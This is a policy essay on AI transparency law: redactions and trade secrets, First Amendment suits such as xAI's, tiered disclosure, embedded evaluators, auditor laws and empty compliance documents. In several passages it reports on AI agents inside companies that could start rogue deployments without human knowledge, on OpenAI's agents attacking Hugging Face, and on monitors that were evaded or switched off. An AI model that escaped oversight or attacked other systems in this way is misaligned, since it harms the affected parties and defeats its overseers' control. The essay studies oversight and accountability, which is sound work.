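SB 53 lets companies redact their disclosures without an official's approval. The Attorney General could argue in court that a redaction was unnecessary, but the law gives him no routine right to see the unredacted text, so he may have to open an investigation first. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would let companies redact even more, because it also protects "confidential business information", which need not be a trade secret.

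SB 53's duty to justify redactions covers only documents that the law requires. It would not normally apply, for example, to the METR study from which Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

A developer rarely needs to redact its safety framework, because it decides what to include. It can refer to a valuable new test only as "internal evaluations", which leaves no visible gap and needs no justification. Counting the redactions in published frameworks would therefore understate how much companies withhold.

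### The argument for limiting trade-secret claims

Hattingh (2025) argues in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that broad trade-secret claims could leave these laws with little effect. The paper examines the state bills as they stood in September 2025. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to include knowledge of what doesn't work, or even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability.

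Suppose a developer invents an efficient safety test that rivals could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, leaving readers unable to judge whether it was any good. A company could also redact embarrassing material that only arguably qualifies as a trade secret, since nobody checks the claim unless it reaches court.

Hattingh proposes that developers should not be able to redact a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how developers manage them. They could still redact it for security reasons. Developers would submit their redactions to the Attorney General, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials contest secrecy claims, and California denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data.

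The case for strong protection is that publication permanently destroys a trade secret. xAI argues that companies won't invest in new methods they can't protect, and this applies to safety research too. Hattingh's exception would do the most harm to the developer with the most original and informative test, while a rival that used a standard test would lose nothing. Legislators could limit this harm by requiring developers to disclose only enough detail to judge whether a test is adequate. His second proposal is easier to accept, because an official can check a redaction without publishing the secret.

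### Trade secrets as property

The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish the company's test data. The Supreme Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

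For several years the law had promised secrecy, so publishing data Monsanto submitted in that period could be a taking. Publishing data it submitted after Congress changed the law would not be a taking, because the company knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products. The court left the law in force because Monsanto could seek compensation, so Hattingh is mistaken in writing that it struck down part of the law.

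A federal appeals court in Boston went further in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts wanted to publish the ingredients of cigarette brands where this could reduce public health risks. The court found that the tobacco companies could expect secrecy, even though no official had promised it, because the law had traditionally protected such recipes. It wanted the state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets.

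SB 53 is fairly safe from this kind of challenge because it lets companies redact trade secrets. But Hattingh warns that full protection now could lead developers to expect it permanently, which would make a stricter law harder to defend later. Legislators could reduce that risk by writing a public-interest exception into the law before developers form that expectation.

A 2025 ruling suggests that such an exception could survive. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to disclose price information. xAI cites that case when it contrasts AB 2013 with narrower laws under which someone must decide whether the public needs the particular information. Hattingh's exception would require a similar decision.

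### When the state can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as to speak, so a company can challenge a disclosure law even if it has no trade secret to lose. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts use one of three tests to decide such challenges.

| Test | When courts apply it | What the law must satisfy |
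|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, if a law dictates what someone must say | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual disclosures in commercial speech | The facts are uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial interest, and the duty is not unduly burdensome |

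Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most survive the *Zauderer* test. The test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Some judges would apply the test only to misleading advertising.

Judges also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones. It later rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI.

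In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that California could require companies to publish their existing policies, but objected to making them address politically charged subjects in categories the state had chosen.

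### xAI's suit against the training-data law

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, much as the EU's AI Act does. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022.

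xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary the next day that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argues that fuller disclosure would take its property without compensation. It had begun building its datasets in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and says it expected the law to keep protecting them. On speech, xAI argues that the law compels it to speak and favours some viewpoints by exempting models for security, aircraft and national defence. It also calls the law too vague, since the text never defines "dataset".

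On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). On xAI's property claim, he agreed that information about datasets could be a trade secret but faulted the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI had not alleged that its own sources, quantities or cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts can seal such evidence if a company fears that describing a secret in court will reveal it.

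The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he left open whether the law demands more than necessary and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point. He found the vagueness claim less persuasive because xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

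xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California's supporters on appeal include the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for a relaxed test when a law provides accurate information about commercial products. At a hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

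OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without suing, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* takes this as a sign that companies can comply without revealing trade secrets. It might also mean their summaries are vague.

Developers also have a reason to say little that is not a trade-secret interest: a list of sources can help copyright holders, as well as rivals, and developers want to avoid copyright claims. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which is suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission, filed a brief supporting the law, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*.

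### What the case means for safety disclosures

A broad ruling for xAI on speech grounds could threaten the public disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling on property or vagueness grounds would probably do less damage to other laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Two of California's supporters told Transformer that xAI would probably lose. Other companies or trade groups could still bring a similar case against SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, which signed the industry letter about that bill, has already challenged the state's climate-disclosure laws on speech grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to suspend those laws in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

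A requirement to publish safety frameworks should be fairly easy to defend, because the frameworks describe a company's own practices, much like the existing policies in *X Corp.* A requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments is more open to challenge, because the summaries require judgement. The Ninth Circuit blocked another California law partly because it made online companies "opine on" risks to children, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount. But those reports concerned harmful content, much of it written by other people, while an AI developer assesses its own product.

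California may also find it harder to show that safety disclosures are commercial speech. Bernal relied on training summaries being useful to customers, whereas safety disclosures are largely meant to protect other people. The state could reply that businesses want to know whether a supplier's model might attack other companies' systems, and the Hugging Face attack strengthens that reply.

Confidential reports to officials are probably safer from challenge, because Bernal distinguished them from disclosures made directly to the public. If courts struck down only the public duties, the state would still receive incident reports. But groups such as the Midas Project would lose the legal guarantee of documents they can compare with a company's conduct.

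### Whether reporting protects the largest companies

Even a disclosure that reveals no secrets can affect competition, because large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules OpenAI wants in California could create a "moat" around established developers. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 25% of revenue for a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million, 1% for a company with $500 million and 0.025% for one with $20 billion.

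SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups most of this burden, but a challenger just above it would spend 40 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the biggest company. The threshold also exempts a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Anthropic proposed an alternative threshold based on research spending, which could include such a company.

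Publishing a framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the objection that regulation shields established developers from competition is weak against disclosure itself. It is stronger against the constant monitoring that OpenAI proposes, which the company says requires "meaningful compute". Disclosure can also help newcomers by letting customers compare them with famous rivals, and Bommasani and colleagues expect transparency to advance competition. If published documents did reveal the leading developers' secrets, as companies fear, they would reduce those developers' advantage over competitors.

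### Whether seeing a rival's progress speeds up a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that an AI race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In their model, each team chooses how cautious to be, and more caution lowers the chance of disaster but slows the team down.

Take a simple version with two teams that care only about winning. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its caution equals its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and the team with the higher capability minus caution wins. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is

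caution = capability / 2.

The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its average caution is 1/3. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader can afford

caution = its lead over the other team.

The average lead is also 1/3, so disclosure leaves the average danger unchanged. But it makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. A leader at 0.9 would choose a caution level of 0.45 without seeing its rival. It would cut this to 0.1 if it learned that the rival was at 0.8, and raise it to 0.7 if it learned that the rival was at 0.2.

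Real developers also care about avoiding disaster, so these numbers are not a forecast. The model also assumes that a leader relaxes once it knows it is far ahead, which doesn't always happen. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience.

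Disclosing safeguards is more likely to ease a race between developers than disclosing progress is. A developer that can see its rival testing carefully has less reason to fear that it will lose the lead by running its own tests. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators could provide some of that reassurance, if the evaluators publish what they find.

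## Who should see what, and who checks it

Evaluators who work inside a company can read records that would help attackers or rivals if published. Legislators can therefore ease the conflict between scrutiny and secrecy by deciding who sees each piece of information. Under tiered disclosure, the public gets a summary, while regulators or auditors get the detail. If a developer's monitoring failed a test, for example, the public might learn that it failed and the regulator might also learn which behaviour it missed, but only the testers would know how to repeat the attack.

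### What each audience can do

Journalists, researchers and campaign groups can compare a company's promises with its conduct without the company's permission, as the Midas Project did. But anything published for them is also available to attackers and rivals, and they can't check claims about records they never see. They may also judge an honest developer more harshly than one that says little.

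Regulators can compare companies, demand more documents and order changes, but they can also lose secrets through a leak or a hack. An office without technical staff may come to rely on the companies' own explanations, and officials may hesitate to act against a large local employer.

Outside evaluators can examine the records behind a report and run their own tests, but they also see the company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators could take these secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies and evaluators have discussed letting company staff watch evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but could discourage employees from speaking frankly. The company also usually decides whether to invite evaluators back, which could bias their judgement.

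Other developers who see a disclosure can fix a weakness that their own models share. But they may also learn about a competitor's plans, and they have a commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of that competitor's models.

One reasonable allocation would look like this:

| Information | Who gets the detail | What the public gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, and who can stop a release | Everyone | The full text | It reveals no technical weakness, and anyone can compare it with conduct |
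| Lobbying positions and political spending | Everyone | The full record, except small donors' names | Attackers can't use it |
| Tests for dangerous skills | Evaluators | Scores, number of questions and who wrote them | The answers could teach the skill |
| Computing power used in training | Regulators | A rounded total after release | Officials need exact figures early to apply thresholds |
| Use of internal models, including for AI research | Regulators and evaluators | A yearly summary | Reports on released models miss it, but a sudden change could alarm rivals |
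| Monitoring of agents and security of model weights | Evaluators, on the company's premises | The evaluators' verdict and what they couldn't check | Each extra copy could help an attacker |
| Incidents | Regulators and victims | An account once someone has fixed the weakness | Victims need to repair their systems first |
| A way past safeguards that works on several models | Affected developers and regulators | A description after the fix | Rivals are also the defenders |

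### Sharing among rivals

The work in the last row suits the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group whose members have agreed to share such information. Antitrust law limits what they can safely share. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself, but courts become suspicious when rivals exchange prices or production plans, because this can help the rivals avoid competing.

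In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A Forum member can therefore warn the others about a new attack at fairly low legal risk. An agreement to hold back models until every member had fixed the problem would be riskier, even if the motive was safety, because customers would have fewer choices. The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. A regulator could also send the warning itself and let each company decide separately what to do.

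### Checking a claim

A confidential report is still only the company's word unless someone checks it. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on the outcome.

Suppose a developer claims that a person reviews every change its AI agents make to its training code, but 5% of changes actually skip the review. An evaluator who draws 60 changes at random will find at least one unreviewed change with a probability of

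1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The evaluator's control over the sample matters more than the volume of documents a company hands over. The evaluator doesn't need to read much, but must be able to choose from all the changes. If the company picks the 60 changes the evaluator reads, or if the unreviewed changes belong to a project outside the agreed scope, the evaluator may have no chance of finding any of them.

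Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Tests of the final model also reveal little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

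### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, the nonprofit that later studied Anthropic's pace of progress, has tested this kind of access more widely than anyone else. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

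METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR published the report in May, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the public warning evidently did not ensure adequate monitoring.

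METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could use. No company had the right to approve the public report itself, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any company could leave without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

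METR stands by its conclusions, which are easier to believe because it is open about these concessions. The most damaging concession is allowing companies to withdraw silently, because a company could take part, see that the findings were bad and leave, and readers would think it had never joined.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages developers to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them or how they would report.

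By October 15, Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a questionable choice because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

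On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

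These terms fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

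Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. This keeps false rumours out of the report. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo can't find the logs, readers will learn only that something is missing.

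Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a danger to certain listed people, but the list does not include outside evaluators.

Both companies also negotiated over who controls publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It now lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

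### The law on auditors

California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405, both signed on September 9, 2026, regulate who may check AI systems. SB 813 creates independent verification organizations, which are auditors credentialed by the state as experts in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the bill, officials must consider whether an applicant has the necessary expertise and is free from the developer's control. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the developer, but not payment that depends on the result.

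AB 1405 requires ordinary AI auditors to register and will ban unregistered ones starting in January 2029. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for what the audit covers. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the registry, May 1 and December 1, 2027. The law applies only to audits of compliance with state law, so it probably doesn't cover risk assessments like METR's.

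Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, whereas Illinois's will from 2028. In California, the main incentive to hire one is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system underwent an audit meeting the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An early draft made certification a defence to liability, and a later draft made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators were right to drop these provisions, which would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient verifier.

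### California's plan for mandatory checks

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report behind Newsom's November plan, gives the fullest account of what could come next. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the 85-page document with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency office.

Under the plan, the state would set baseline standards and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests. For example, if a standard required developers to detect agents that leave a test environment, a verifier might release a harmless agent and measure how long the developer took to notice. Verifiers would check models throughout training, development and deployment, and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke a verifier's licence if it lacked independence or expertise.

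The plan also recommends that California consider assigning verifiers itself, so that companies can't choose who examines them. Besides the 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, it would let officials order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown, which the developer could challenge in court.

None of this is law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), Newsom said on December 1 that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare. Becerra, who succeeds him as governor, has called the report "a starting point that I will build on".

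### Goodwill, leaks and trust

Assigning evaluations would address a problem that Rif Saurous of METR acknowledged at a California Senate hearing. Auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, Saurous said, according to CalMatters. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so the pressure comes from its need for access, not only from money.

In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made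 these changes together, so random assignment alone might have achieved less. Measuring a chimney's emissions again is also much easier than confirming that an AI agent is safe.

California would also have few qualified verifiers to assign. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a ban on embedding at two companies at once would make the shortage worse.

Regulators face a similar shortage of experts, and each confidential copy of a document creates another chance of a leak. If four organisations hold a copy and each has a 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

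1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11%.

AB 1405 adds to this risk by requiring auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. California could reduce the risk by letting officials read the most dangerous details on the developer's premises and keep only the conclusions. But the officials would still need enough expertise to notice when a verifier's conclusion didn't follow from the evidence.

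The public would have to trust both the verifier and the state. SB 813's yearly reports from verifiers cover their methods and funding but not what they found at any company. People who can't repeat an audit can still judge it if they know who paid for it, what the evaluators asked to see and what the company refused. Apollo calls its right to publish such facts "meta-transparency", and legislators could make that right a condition of every audit. The state could also publish how many serious faults verifiers had found at each company and how many remained. If a company had fixed only 3 of 12 faults after a year, voters could ask officials why without knowing how to exploit the faults.

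## When disclosure becomes a formality

A safety framework, an audit report or a training-data summary can meet every legal requirement and still give readers no useful information. A disclosure is a formality if it satisfies the rule but would read the same whether the company was careful or careless.

Suppose half of all developers are careful. If 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones write that they "apply appropriate safeguards", a reader who finds the phrase should raise the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to only

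95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

Suppose a developer's framework names the test result that would block a release and the person who decides. If 60% of careful developers would publish those details but only 15% of careless ones would, the chance that this developer is careful rises from 50% to 80%.

Researchers have no list of careful developers to check disclosures against, so they count the facts that companies disclose, ask whether the companies' promises are specific enough that a reader could tell if they were broken, and look for documents that should exist but don't.

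### What companies tell the public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored each answer separately. The companies could then reply, and their replies raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the questions in 2025 were new and only nine were unchanged. The group of companies also changed. Six of them did not submit their own reports, so the researchers searched for public information instead. Those six averaged about half the score of the others.

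Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The index is therefore good evidence that particular companies withdrew information, but weak evidence of how much disclosure declined overall.

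| Subject | Average score | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Eight companies earned no points |
| Use of the model | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its model |
| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and the business software company Writer gave a training total |
| Risks | 32% | Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release |

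Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked. Omitting these tests matters more for safety than omitting an organisation chart, but a company loses one point for either.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, which is very little for this industry. Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. A company could also score well with poor safeguards, as long as it described them fully.

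Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored an average of 11.2 points higher on the index than the others. This counts xAI as a signatory, though it signed only one chapter. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points. The Code appeared while the researchers were already scoring, and they doubt that it affected the results. One of the index's leaders also helped write the Code.

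### Safety frameworks that commit companies to little

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks 12 companies' frameworks for nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, ways of holding the company to account and a process for updating the framework. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight specify when the company would halt development.

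A count like this shows what companies write about but not how firmly they commit to it. For example, METR includes xAI among the companies with thresholds, although xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same 12 companies much more strictly, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%. By METR's count, all 12 frameworks include something on accountability, but seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

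The grades depend on the choice of criteria, and some of the researchers had helped design the scheme behind them. The standard is also demanding for a new industry, because it comes from one with decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that adopted the best practices already found across its rivals' frameworks would score 54%, so the low grades don't simply reflect impossible demands.

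Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. By that standard, large parts of these frameworks were formalities in late 2025. The study was done before SB 53 took effect. It also graded only the documents, so some companies may have been more careful in practice than their frameworks suggest.

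### Missing audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gives researchers a longer record of how companies respond to an AI disclosure law. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen applicants have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check it for racial and gender bias. They must post the results and tell applicants about the software.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for these documents, as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

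Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the employers that posted no audit had broken New York City's law on hiring software. The law covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one. Reviewers of Britain's Modern Slavery Act could at least estimate how many companies had failed to comply, because turnover helps determine who must publish a statement.

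Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. If software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 40/50 = 0.8, and American officials treat anything lower as a possible sign of discrimination. But employers with bad results had good reason not to post them. Suppose 80 of 100 employers have ratios above 0.8 and half of those 80 publish their audits, while only one of the other 20 does. Then 40 of the 41 published audits, or 98%, show ratios above 0.8, although only 80% of all the employers have them.

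The documents that did appear were hard to use. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that many employers buried them among other disclosures or wrote them in jargon. The city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Two audits that report the same ratio may therefore have used very different methods and evidence.

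In December 2025 the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations in the same group (AI Audits USA, *Local Law 144 statistics*). Officials had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

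SB 53 sets numerical thresholds, so frontier developers have less room to argue that it doesn't apply to them. But they still decide whether an event counts as an incident and whether a revision counts as a material change. Outsiders who find no report can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the developer decided it didn't have to report.

### Early filings on training data

California's AB 2013 requires summaries of training data. The resulting documents are easier to find but often contain little information. According to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), OpenAI's summary is short and touches on all 12 required topics, while Anthropic's is more structured. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both summaries are general and omit details of particular datasets.

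Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law requires a "high-level" summary of training data but never defines the term and provides no mechanism for checking compliance. A company that chose its data carefully could publish much the same summary as one that took whatever it could find.

Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* accuses Anthropic of having a model write its summary. The accusation rests mainly on the result of an AI-text detector, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. Model Republic also found the word "DRAFT" in the document's title, which suggests haste. But even a summary written by a model could be informative if it contained specific facts that someone had checked.

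Some companies did not complete even the formality. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no training data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI that followed the European Commission's template. The check took place before the Commission could impose fines, so it shows how the companies treated a legal duty that nobody was yet enforcing.

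No comparable study of compliance with SB 53 appears to exist. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned only one clause of one company's framework, which is too little to judge the law as a whole.

### Why companies write empty documents

Vague wording is safer than precise wording for a company that must keep the promises it publishes. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even in clauses about pausing development. Several companies also measured risk against their competitors' models, which would let them all lower their standards together.

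Legislators could require each framework to state which test result triggers action, what the company must then do and who can stop a release. A company could still choose a lax threshold unless officials set a minimum, but readers could compare that threshold with those of its rivals and see whether the company had crossed it.

Goodwin expects other developers to base their AB 2013 summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so two cautious documents could become the industry standard. For 27 of the index's 100 questions, Anthropic's entry is the same stock sentence saying that the information is proprietary. Google sometimes gave reasons specific to the question, which critics can at least dispute.

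Fixed questions that ask for a number, a name or a date work better than sample answers. The index used to award a point for any clear description of what a model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". Wan and colleagues now ask which abilities the developer specifically trained the model to have. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples Wan and colleagues supplied, but IBM filled it in with real figures.

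Direct questions can bring out information that a general promise doesn't. Sixteen companies had promised the US government that they would protect their model weights, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some for the first time in response to the index's question.

Published metrics become targets, as heart surgeons' death rates did. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much a good score reflects training on the test material. The rankings may make disclosure a target too. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a high one.

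Regulators could keep test questions secret and change only part of a disclosure form each year. If they changed too much, nobody could tell whether the companies or the questions had changed, which is the problem the index has now.

### The incentive not to test

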